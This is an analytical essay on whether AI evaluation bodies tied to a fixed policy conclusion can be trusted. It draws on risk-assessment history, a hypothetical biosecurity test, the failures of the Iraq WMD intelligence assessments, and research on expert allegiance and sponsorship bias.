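# Independence and credibility of AI evaluation bodies tied to a fixed policy conclusion

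## What it means for an evaluation body to be tied to a policy conclusion

An AI evaluation body tests AI systems, or reviews evidence about them, and reports what the systems can do and what harm they could cause. Governments and the public rely on these reports because few people can check an AI system themselves. Some of these bodies work under a government or company that has already decided what should be done about AI, and it is unclear how far outsiders should trust them.

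One example is the US government's AI testing centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which belongs to the Commerce Department. In October 2026 CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Four weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

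The White House is open about its AI policy. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race for "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, and adds, "We intend to win it." Under the new arrangement, the officials who hear first about the dangers of American AI systems would work for the office trying to win that race. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared someone might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money.

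The account of the request relies on two anonymous former officials, who did not claim that anyone had changed a finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have little to check.

### What evaluators do, and who they are

Evaluators do roughly three kinds of work. They test capabilities by giving a system tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and counting how often it succeeds. They test safeguards by trying to get around the refusals and filters meant to stop misuse. They also review the developer's own test results and judge whether those results support its argument that the system is safe enough to release.

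Evaluating AI takes more judgement than an outsider might expect. In an Associated Press interview, the researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so an evaluator who does not read through its steps can miss a huge mistake along the way. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Two competent and honest evaluators can therefore choose different tests and interpret the same result differently. This gives a director who prefers one answer plenty of room to influence those choices.

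Four kinds of organisation do most of the work:

- Government institutes, such as CAISSI and Britain's AI Security Institute, test models from the leading companies. CAISSI does so under voluntary agreements.
- Evaluation firms work for the developers themselves, from outside or embedded in the company. The developer can limit what they see, or stop using them.
- Non-profit evaluators, such as METR in California, live largely on donations. They still need a developer's permission to test a model that it has not released.
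- International scientific panels, such as the group of experts behind the International AI Safety Report, run no tests of their own. They review the research that others have published.

### Goals, policies and findings

A policy conclusion is fixed if someone decided what should be done before the assessment meant to inform that decision. An evaluation body is tied to such a conclusion if its director or funder is committed to it, or if its mandate includes it. Commitments vary widely in how much they leave open, so it helps to distinguish between a fixed goal, a fixed policy and a fixed finding.

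Car safety shows how harmless a fixed goal can be. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards. Its mission is to save lives and lower the economic cost of crashes. The agency is not neutral about road deaths, but its goal does not determine what score the next car should get, and an engineer who passes a bad car works against that goal. The goal may bias the agency towards caution, since it has more to fear from passing a dangerous car than from failing a sound one. This bias is mild, and readers can see it and allow for it.

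A fixed policy conclusion is a commitment to a particular course of action, such as "no new regulation" or "no further development until we have stricter rules". The mandate of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contains one. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he told it to evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, judged that the centre's primary role stayed largely the same. That seems fair for the testing work, because opposing foreign regulation doesn't commit the centre to any finding about what a model can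 do. A tester there could still report that an American model is good at breaking into networks, but a colleague may then have to explain to a foreign government why rules for that model are unnecessary.

When the finding is fixed, the evaluation body has decided before testing that the product is safe, or that it is too dangerous to release. It may still run the tests, but only to supply material for the report. A reader learns nothing about the product from a report that would have come out the same whatever the tests showed.

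Whether a fixed policy also fixes an evaluation body's findings depends in large part on the reason officials give for the policy. For example, an imaginary testing centre must report whether a new model gives amateurs real help in making a pathogen, and its minister has ruled out regulation. If the minister argues that a rival country will build the same model anyway, and that falling behind would be worse than the risk, the centre can report any result, because she has accepted the risk whatever its size. If she instead defends the same policy by arguing that regulation is pointless because these models give amateurs no real help, a finding that the model does help would contradict her in public, so the centre can comfortably report only that it does not.

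Governments usually argue both that the race matters and that the risks are manageable, and the more they rely on the second claim, the less freedom their evaluators have. Even a minister who openly accepts the risk would rather hear that it is small. The change from a fixed policy to a fixed finding is therefore gradual. A workable test is to ask, before anyone runs an experiment, which possible results the director could publish without giving up the policy.

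The law can also make a policy depend on a finding, as in the US Supreme Court's 1980 "Benzene Decision." The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had set a workplace standard for benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* recounts that the standard followed from a policy of reducing workplace carcinogens as far as technology allowed, whether or not the actual concentrations posed a significant risk. The court struck down the standard, holding that the agency could regulate benzene only if it first determined that benzene posed a significant risk of harm. The ruling pushed regulators to measure risks before acting on them, which was surely an improvement. But it presumably also gave any agency already set on a strict standard a new reason to want its scientists to find a significant risk.

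The benzene policy was restrictive, but a body can also be tied to a permissive one. An evaluator whose funder campaigns for a pause in AI development is in the same position as one whose minister has ruled out regulation. The same test applies to both. For example, if the campaigning funder could not accept a report that a new model is harmless, the evaluator's finding is fixed.

### Risk assessment and risk management

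American regulators argued about a version of this problem long before anyone tested AI systems. After bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress ordered a study of how federal agencies judge chemical risks. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), is usually called the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment from risk management, and much later thinking about risk starts from that distinction.

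Risk assessment, in the Red Book's sense, is the use of the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. It has up to four steps:

1. Hazard identification: does the substance cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of harm change with the amount?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of it do people meet, before or after controls?
4. Risk characterisation: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

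Risk management is the choice of what to do, based on the risk assessment, engineering data, and social, economic and political concerns. The steps apply only loosely to AI, but they show how little a single test covers. A capability test mostly belongs to hazard identification. Exposure covers how many people will use the model and how well its safeguards hold. Deciding whether to release the model is part of risk management, and no test result settles that decision.

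The committee wanted to keep the two apart to protect credibility. It argued that if people see that the economic or political effects of a decision have influenced the science, they stop believing the assessment, and the decision itself may lose legitimacy. It added that the mere perception of such influence can do the same damage. An informal channel to the White House could therefore reduce trust in CAISSI even if nobody at the centre ever alters a result.

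The committee compared several agencies and found no clear evidence that interference depended on how far an agency had separated its scientists from its policy staff, and it did not conclude that assessors should work in a separate organisation. The agencies differed in so many ways that the committee called predictions about the effect of separation a matter of judgement, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. Isolation also has drawbacks, because assessors need to know which options are under discussion to estimate exposure under each, and decision-makers need to hear from assessors how uncertain the estimates are. The committee instead preferred a written assessment made public before the agency decides, independent peer review, and uniform guidelines for drawing conclusions from incomplete data. It also wanted decisions not to regulate to be reviewed as carefully as decisions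 to regulate. By these standards, CAISSI's silence is more concerning than its new reporting line.

The distinction between risk assessment and risk management spread quickly. The US Environmental Protection Agency endorsed it in 1984 and, according to EPA (2015), made risk management responsible for comparing regulatory strategies and analyzing their economic and social effects. The Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, calls for a "functional separation" of the two. The separation is not meant to be complete, since the code also has risk managers set the policy for an assessment in advance, in consultation with the assessors.

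Critics doubt that risk assessment can be completely separated from risk management. In *Product, not process!*, an article on food safety, a sociologist objects that every risk assessment contains value judgements. In the sociologist's example, scientists may know exactly how harm rises with the dose of a food additive, but a regulator cannot work out the acceptable limit from the data alone. An epistemologist answers that setting the limit is management. He is right about that example, but the Red Book's committee gave a better one. Scientists often have data only for high doses and must pick a mathematical model to estimate the effect of low ones. The data do not settle which model to use, and the choice can change the estimate. The committee called choices of this kind "risk assessment policy" and accepted that no assessment can be completely free of them. AI evaluators face a similar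 gap whenever they infer harm in the world from a laboratory test.

Assessors can try to keep policy judgments out of their work by refusing to go beyond the data, but this creates other problems. *Discussion on the boundary of risk assessment and risk management* describes an October 2011 report by Japan's Food Safety Commission on radioactive substances in food. The commission concluded that an extra cumulative dose above about 100 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) could raise the risk to health, and that it could not assess smaller doses. One public comment dismissed the report as "merely a data trove" because it did not estimate how much the risk rose even above that level. When an assessment stops there, the officials who must set a limit have to make the missing estimate themselves, so they take on the assessors' role, which separating assessment from management was supposed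 to prevent.

Even the choice of what to assess is partly a policy choice. *The Role of Cumulative Risk Assessment in Decisions about Environmental Justice* reports that in 2009 the National Research Council noted a growing concern that past assessments had been too narrow, because they left out the combined effect of several exposures on the same community. The distinction between assessment and policy still seems worth keeping, because although it cannot remove value judgements from an assessment, it obliges assessors to state which of their choices the evidence did not settle. If a body tied to a policy conclusion does this, its readers have a chance to notice where the director's preference might have influenced the assessment.

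### Policy-based evidence making

Critics use the term "policy-based evidence making", a play on "evidence-based policy making", for commissioning research to support a policy that somebody has already chosen. Anne Glover, when she was the European Commission's chief scientific adviser, illustrated it with an imaginary commissioner who decides over a weekend that Europe should ban credit cards because they lead to debt, then tells the head of department on Monday morning to find the evidence.

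"Tied to a policy conclusion" is an insult that people can apply to any government-funded research, even when the research doesn't deserve it. A government may adopt a policy first and then pay someone to find out whether it works. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that, according to Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump*, called on AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for government testing before release. A study of how many companies comply and how often the tests catch a dangerous model would come after the decision, but its results could still embarrass the people who made it. A study commissioned to show that voluntary testing is enough could not produce such results, or at least they would not be published.

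In October 2006 the British House of Commons' Science and Technology Committee told ministers not to pick out evidence that supports an agreed policy, and not to commission research to justify one. It accepted that a government may sometimes have good reason to act without evidence or even against it, but insisted that ministers say so openly when they do. This is good advice, because ministers who admit to acting against the evidence have no need to change it to fit the policy.

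The California report is a harder case. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The report's contents do not fit very well with the suspicion that he wanted support for the veto after the fact. Bommasani and colleagues argue neither for nor against any particular bill, and they recommend third-party evaluation and independent checks of developers' safety claims, which would be unlikely advice from experts hired to defend a hands-off policy. The request did affect the report's scope. The group followed its understanding of what the governor had asked for, so it concentrated on the most capable models and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

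## How a fixed conclusion narrows a risk assessment

Most assessments work under limits, as the California report did. A limit counts as narrowing when it excludes questions, evidence, methods or possible findings because of the conclusion the assessment is meant to serve.

A fixed conclusion can narrow a risk assessment when someone sets the question, lists the harms in scope, appoints the experts, picks a comparison, decides how much proof to require, analyses the results, writes the summary or chooses what to publish. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. Each choice can look reasonable on its own, so it helps to follow a single test from beginning to end.

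### A misleading test with true numbers

Take the imaginary testing centre again, under the minister who defends her policy by saying that AI models give amateurs no real help in making a pathogen. The centre now has to test a new model. It recruits people who have never worked in a laboratory and gives them two weeks to complete one difficult step, with a harmless microbe standing in for the dangerous one. Suppose that these would be the results if the centre tried every kind of help:

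| Help available to the novices | Novices who succeed |
|---|---|
| Internet search only | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Last year's model | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| A rival company's current model | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| The new model, safeguards on | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| The new model, after specialists bypass its safeguards | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The minister's officials ask the centre whether the model "as released" helps novices. The company releases the model with its safeguards on, so the question excludes the last row. People who want to make a pathogen will try to get around the safeguards, which makes the question less sensible here than it would be for most products. If the centre publishes the question, outsiders can read it, but only those who know the subject can notice what it leaves out. A body tied to restriction could instead ask whether the model could ever help a novice, and test it only with the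 safeguards off.

The officials also limit the centre to weapons that could kill thousands of people. It therefore never runs a trial on a simpler poison, in which 8 of 50 novices would succeed with internet search and 24 of 50 with the new model. Real proposals set similar limits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That may be a fair way to set priorities, but evaluators who test only for harms above such a threshold won't find the smaller ones, and their readers won't know that anything is missing. A restrictive body could err in the other direction by treating success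 at one laboratory step as a completed attack and ignoring the other steps an attacker would have to complete.

The centre next chooses six advisers from twelve qualified biologists, who split evenly on whether written instructions can make up for a lack of practical skill. It appoints five who doubt it and one who doesn't. It can then report, truthfully, that five of its six experts expected the model to add little. Outsiders can see that the six are qualified, but not who was passed over. A group campaigning for a pause could just as easily appoint the other six. A panel can also become one-sided without anyone planning it, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, as Kalkar and colleagues point out.

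The choice of comparison probably matters most. The new model's success rate is 18 percentage points above internet search, six above last year's model and two above the rival's. Comparing it with the rival's model shows what this release adds when people can already use the rival's, while comparing it with internet search shows what AI has added altogether. The centre uses last year's model, which is defensible for one assessment but misleading if it does so every time. If the model before last year's had helped 8 novices out of 50, the centre could have reported a modest six-point rise three times in a row while the success rate nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%. Readers can see which comparison the centre chose, but not how the others would have come out. A restrictive body could compare the model with no help at all, without even a search engine, and so attribute to the model everything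 the novices could have read online.

The centre then announces that it will report only a statistically significant increase, meaning one so large that chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. This rule is ordinary in science, but with groups of 50, the new model would have to help about 21 novices to pass, nearly twice as many as last year's model did. How much proof to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the centre has decided, without saying so, that a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. A reader who knows some statistics can work this out from the group sizes. A restrictive body could reverse the burden of proof and call the model dangerous until someone shows that it is safe, which no trial of this size could do.

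When the results come in, an analyst notices that five of the successful novices took a biology course at university, four in the new model's group and one in the older model's. He removes all five because they weren't true novices. The new model now has 10 successes out of 46 (22%) and the older one 10 out of 49 (20%). He probably wouldn't have looked into their education if they had failed. A footnote might disclose the exclusions, but readers wouldn't learn that he decided on them after seeing the results. An analyst who wanted a frightening number could keep all five and also count the novices who nearly finished.

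The summary's statement that "We found no significant increase in novices' success" is true, but most readers will take it to mean that the model doesn't help. The results would also fit a real increase of up to about 18 points, as page 40 of the full report explains. A body committed to restriction could use the same table to announce that AI makes untrained people five times as likely to succeed, and leave out that specialists had bypassed the safeguards for them. Anyone can catch either trick by comparing the summary with the full report.

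The centre publishes only the summary and withholds the rest on security grounds. Those grounds may be genuine, since the details could help an attacker, but without the group sizes, the footnote and page 40, outsiders lose their best chance of noticing the earlier choices. CAISSI's silence about its research creates the same problem, whatever the reason for it. Restrictive bodies can also publish selectively, by quickly releasing an alarming result and holding back a later trial that fails to reproduce it.

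Every figure the centre released is correct, and the minister can now quote 22% against 20%. But nobody outside the centre knows that half of the novices would succeed if someone bypassed the safeguards.

### The assessments of Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, while the Bush administration was making its case for war, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, no biological weapons stocks and no substantial chemical weapons stocks. The WMD Commission, appointed by the president and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported on the errors in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq describes narrowing at nearly every stage, this time in a way that exaggerated the danger.

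The estimate's title, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, presupposed that the programs existed. Much of the nuclear case depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Analysts asked whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and effectively set aside the evidence that they were better suited to rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

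Analysts also reversed the burden of proof. The CIA's nuclear specialists told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The government required Iraq to prove it had disarmed, which was a reasonable demand, but the analysts in effect used it as a rule of evidence. The commission thought they should have set a more objective rule.

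Another fault the commission found was "layering", which meant building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. One senior analyst said that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then an informant code-named Curveball invented a story that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The specialists believed it and moved away from that view, reasoning that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

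One of the estimate's warnings, that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War of 1991, came on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Patricia Wald, a member of the commission, says the public version dropped 15 of the original 40 caveats. In *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006), she also objects to the phrase "most agencies believe", because the agencies that disagreed were the most expert ones, namely the Energy Department on centrifuges and the Air Force on drones.

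In Britain, the assessment narrowed mainly at the last two stages. In September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes Britain's official intelligence assessments. Lord Butler reviewed the episode in 2004, and Fox News' *Raw Data* reprints many of his conclusions. He found that the committee had mostly reported its intelligence correctly in its confidential assessments, but that the dossier left out warnings about how little intelligence there was. No single statement went beyond what the committee believed, but the judgements went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence, and readers may have thought it was fuller and firmer than it was. The dossier also repeated a claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining which weapons. The Acronym Institute notes in its summary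 of the review that the claim only ever referred to battlefield weapons.

### How an assessment goes wrong without an order

None of the reviews of 2004 and 2005 concluded that anyone had pressured the analysts into their errors. The Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence of political pressure, and every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement because of pressure. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reached a similar finding about Iraq's weapons in July 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Its Democratic members objected, and the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that they saw ample evidence of senior officials intimidating analysts. Butler found no deliberate distortion, and no sign that policy concerns had skewed the JIC's assessments in any direction. But he thought that helping with a document the government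 wanted for its advocacy had strained the committee's neutrality.

In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a policy office under Douglas Feith that had written its own assessments of the relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda. He called this "inappropriate" because some of the office's conclusions contradicted the consensus of the intelligence agencies, according to FAS's *IG Report on DoD Intel Office*. The department's own account, DVIDS's *IG Report* (2007), leads with his finding that the work was legal and authorised. An example of the disagreement with the agencies came up at a U.S. Senate hearing on the inspector general's report. Feith's office had treated an alleged meeting in Prague between the lead September 11 hijacker and an Iraqi intelligence officer as "key" evidence, although the agencies doubted that it took place.

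Feith's successor, Eric Edelman, replied that the work had been "an exercise in alternative thinking", according to The New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal*. He was partly right, since the Silberman-Robb commission also wanted more people to argue against the agencies' prevailing view. But the commission added that such groups must do more than take a harder line than everyone else. A policy office provides little check if it questions the experts only when they doubt the case for its policy.

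The reviews' finding that analysts were not pressured is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the reviews did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Silberman-Robb commission had no authority to investigate that subject, as a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* shows, and the Senate committee deferred it to a second phase. Both reviews therefore left out the question that mattered most to the presidents and ministers involved, and one of those presidents had appointed the commission's members. Slate's *The Big Idea* argues that the commission recognised only blunt pressure as political and classed anything subtler as "tunnel vision".

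The analysts' denials have limited value too. People usually know whether someone ordered them to change a report, but they can't be very confident about what they would have written for a government that wanted the opposite answer. Experiments on bias test the effect of a preferred answer more directly than testimony.

The record contains several ways for an assessment to go wrong without an order:

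- Staff can stay silent because they know what is coming. Energy Department officials who had rejected the theory about the tubes still accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They told the commission, in words that Wald quotes, that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.
- They can lean towards caution for good reasons and not tell the reader. Analysts knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they moved towards a worst-case analysis, which the estimate did not mention.
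- They can write for a reader they hope to please. The president's daily reports seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep him interested, in a phrase of the commission's that the Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) picks out.
- They can absorb someone else's wording. A British Academy article recalls that Lord Hutton, who led an earlier British inquiry, thought the JIC's chairman may have been "subconsciously influenced" by suggestions from the prime minister's press staff.

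None of this proves that the policy caused the errors. Analysts had suspected for years that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons. They had reason to, since they had discovered in 1991 that his nuclear programme was far larger than they had thought. Other countries' intelligence services also wrongly concluded in 2002 that he was hiding weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes that the shift in the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers. Most plausibly, the belief came first and the approach of war made it harder to question. That would be enough to explain why analysts accepted so much weak evidence, and why a reviewer would find no order to do so.

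### When a limit is legitimate

An evaluator could rightly reply that the invented example treats ordinary science as misconduct. Every assessment needs a scope, because no centre can test every task, user and way around a safeguard, and somebody has to pick a comparison and a threshold. So outsiders can't identify narrowing just by finding something an assessment left out.

Evaluators who set a legitimate limit declare it, justify it by something other than the answer they hope for, and leave it open to challenge. The same intelligence agencies did declare their approach in another case, when the CIA's Counterterrorism Center told readers of its paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that it was drawing connections aggressively. Readers could then discount the paper's conclusions accordingly. The October estimate gave no such warning about its worst-case approach.

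Kalkar and colleagues propose rules of this kind for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government would license to check AI systems. Before testing starts, an IVO would record its question, the version of the system, its methods and the evidence it needs to reach a conclusion. It would document and justify any later change, and separate the results of planned tests from those of exploratory ones. Its report would list what it left out and how that limits the conclusion. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Under these rules, the analyst could still have excluded people with a biology course, but he would have had to say so in advance or admit that he had changed the plan.

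It is harder to check whether a limit is justified than whether it was declared, because almost any limit has some respectable reason behind it. A useful test is whether the evaluators would have set the same limit if they had expected the opposite result. The centre's comparison with last year's model might pass this test. But if the older model had done unusually badly, making the new one look alarming, the minister's officials would probably have preferred a comparison with the rival's model.

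Even an honest declaration can fail if readers never reach it. To address this, British intelligence assessments since the Butler review have carried a front-page box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of the Chilcot inquiry's report. The testing centre could similarly use two sentences under its headline result to say that it did not test the model with the safeguards bypassed and that its trial was too small to rule out a substantial increase.

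Those sentences would make the report honest, but the public still wouldn't know how much the model helps someone who gets past the safeguards. For the public to learn this, someone outside the centre has to be able to demand the missing test or run it. This can be done without making confidential material public. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to an oversight body that can protect such material, publishing a shorter statement of the result and its limits, and letting an arbitrator settle disputes over access.

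## Whether evaluators favour those who direct them, and how much their findings should count

The allegiance effect is a shift in an expert's judgement towards the side that hired or directs them. Researchers can test for it in some kinds of expert by giving two groups the same evidence but different employers. If the groups reach different conclusions, the employer made the difference. The assessments of Iraq's weapons cannot be tested this way, because nobody can rerun them for a government that wanted the opposite answer.

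### Experts who believe they have a side

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files, and misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two common risk-assessment instruments. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgement. The Static-99R is more standardised and relies on facts such as age and past convictions.

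Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, according to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the PCL-R, which runs from 0 to 40, the average gap was about three points, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. In nearly a third of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, which has a stricter scoring method, so stricter scoring seems to reduce the effect of allegiance.

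The researchers randomly assigned the experts to sides, so the experts' earlier opinions can't explain the gap. Pay doesn't fully explain it either, since both groups earned a fee, though some experts may have hoped for more work from the same side. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side strayed further from the right score. The experts also didn't face questioning from the other side's lawyer, as they would have in court.

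The researchers later sent the participants their scores. Murrie told Pacific Standard that when participants were asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, they typically named people in the opposite kind of job from their own. An evaluator's assurance that the employer has no influence, even if sincere, is therefore weak evidence of independence.

Other experiments have given weaker results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's allegation of sexual abuse was credible. They randomly assigned each participant to work for the defence, the lawyers supporting the prosecution, or the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but participants on the defence side emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those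 on the prosecution side did. More than half were students, and participants earned vouchers worth a few euros, so they had less reason for loyalty than a professional with a client. The sample was also too small to detect a slight shift in the ratings.

The change in emphasis still matters for AI, because an evaluator could rate a model fairly but write a one-sided report. Otzipka and Volbert also asked half the participants to compare every piece of evidence with every possible explanation in a grid, a method designed for intelligence analysts. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they stressed.

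An employer can also end up with favourable experts without changing anyone's mind, because people whose convictions suit the employer are more willing to take the job. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 68% would accept a capital case from the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would accept none. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. The psychologists whom a prosecutor could hire supported the death penalty slightly more than the whole group did (3.3 against 3.1 on a nine-point scale), because some of its strongest opponents had ruled themselves out. People may act differently in a real case than they say they would in a survey. But the most worried evaluators could likewise decline to work for an AI company, and the least worried could decline to work for a group campaigning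 for a pause.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike the forensic experts, pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat could lose clients, because each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers re-measure a random fifth of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also linked these auditors' pay to accuracy.

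At the plants that still chose their own auditor, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that couldn't dismiss them. Those plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones cut their emissions the most.

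Under the old system, the regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants still chose their own auditors, and they could often buy an audit for less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Inventing a reading is also a cruder offence than choosing a convenient comparison, and a random re-check would catch it more easily. The resemblance to AI evaluation is still uncomfortable, because the leading AI companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues, largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public.

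### Sponsored research

Medicine has a much larger literature on sponsorship, but it shows cause less clearly because companies choose which studies to pay for. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. For findings about harm, the estimate was too uncertain to show a difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, although only six papers checked this.

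Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a journal version of the review, found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the usual checks for bias. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. Part of the gap may be innocent, since companies have good reason to sponsor trials of their most promising products. The rest could come from choices that a checklist of good methods doesn't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative.

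Sponsorship doesn't always produce more favourable numbers. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports the opposite in animal experiments on a common class of heart drugs. Even so, 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached a conclusion in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 others. The groups are so small that this difference could be due to chance, but it fits the pattern of sponsors' researchers drawing more favourable conclusions than their data support.

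*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995, which are closer to the work of an expert panel. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. Taken literally, this would mean that almost no other authors reached that conclusion, since a probability can't exceed 100%. The figure makes sense as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups and can greatly exceed the ratio of their percentages. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, for example, 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% of those with mixed funding,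 and the odds ratio is 2.9.

An odds ratio of 88 is still very large, but the companies could have sought out authors who already doubted the danger, so it doesn't prove that tobacco money changed anyone's mind. Readers had little chance to allow for either possibility, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who funded them.

### Conviction without money

Researchers may also favour an answer without being paid to. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to answer the same question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Beforehand, the researchers had said whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

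Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration tended to estimate that it increases support for social programmes, while teams against it tended to estimate the opposite. Combinations of five research choices explained about two-thirds of the gap. One choice was whether to count the immigrants in a country or those arriving each year. A careful researcher could defend either measure, so a reviewer who saw only one team's work would have had little reason to suspect bias.

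Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the theory. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau deny that there was an error and stand by their conclusions in their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes the critics as finding no significant effect in 81 of 84 versions of the analysis.

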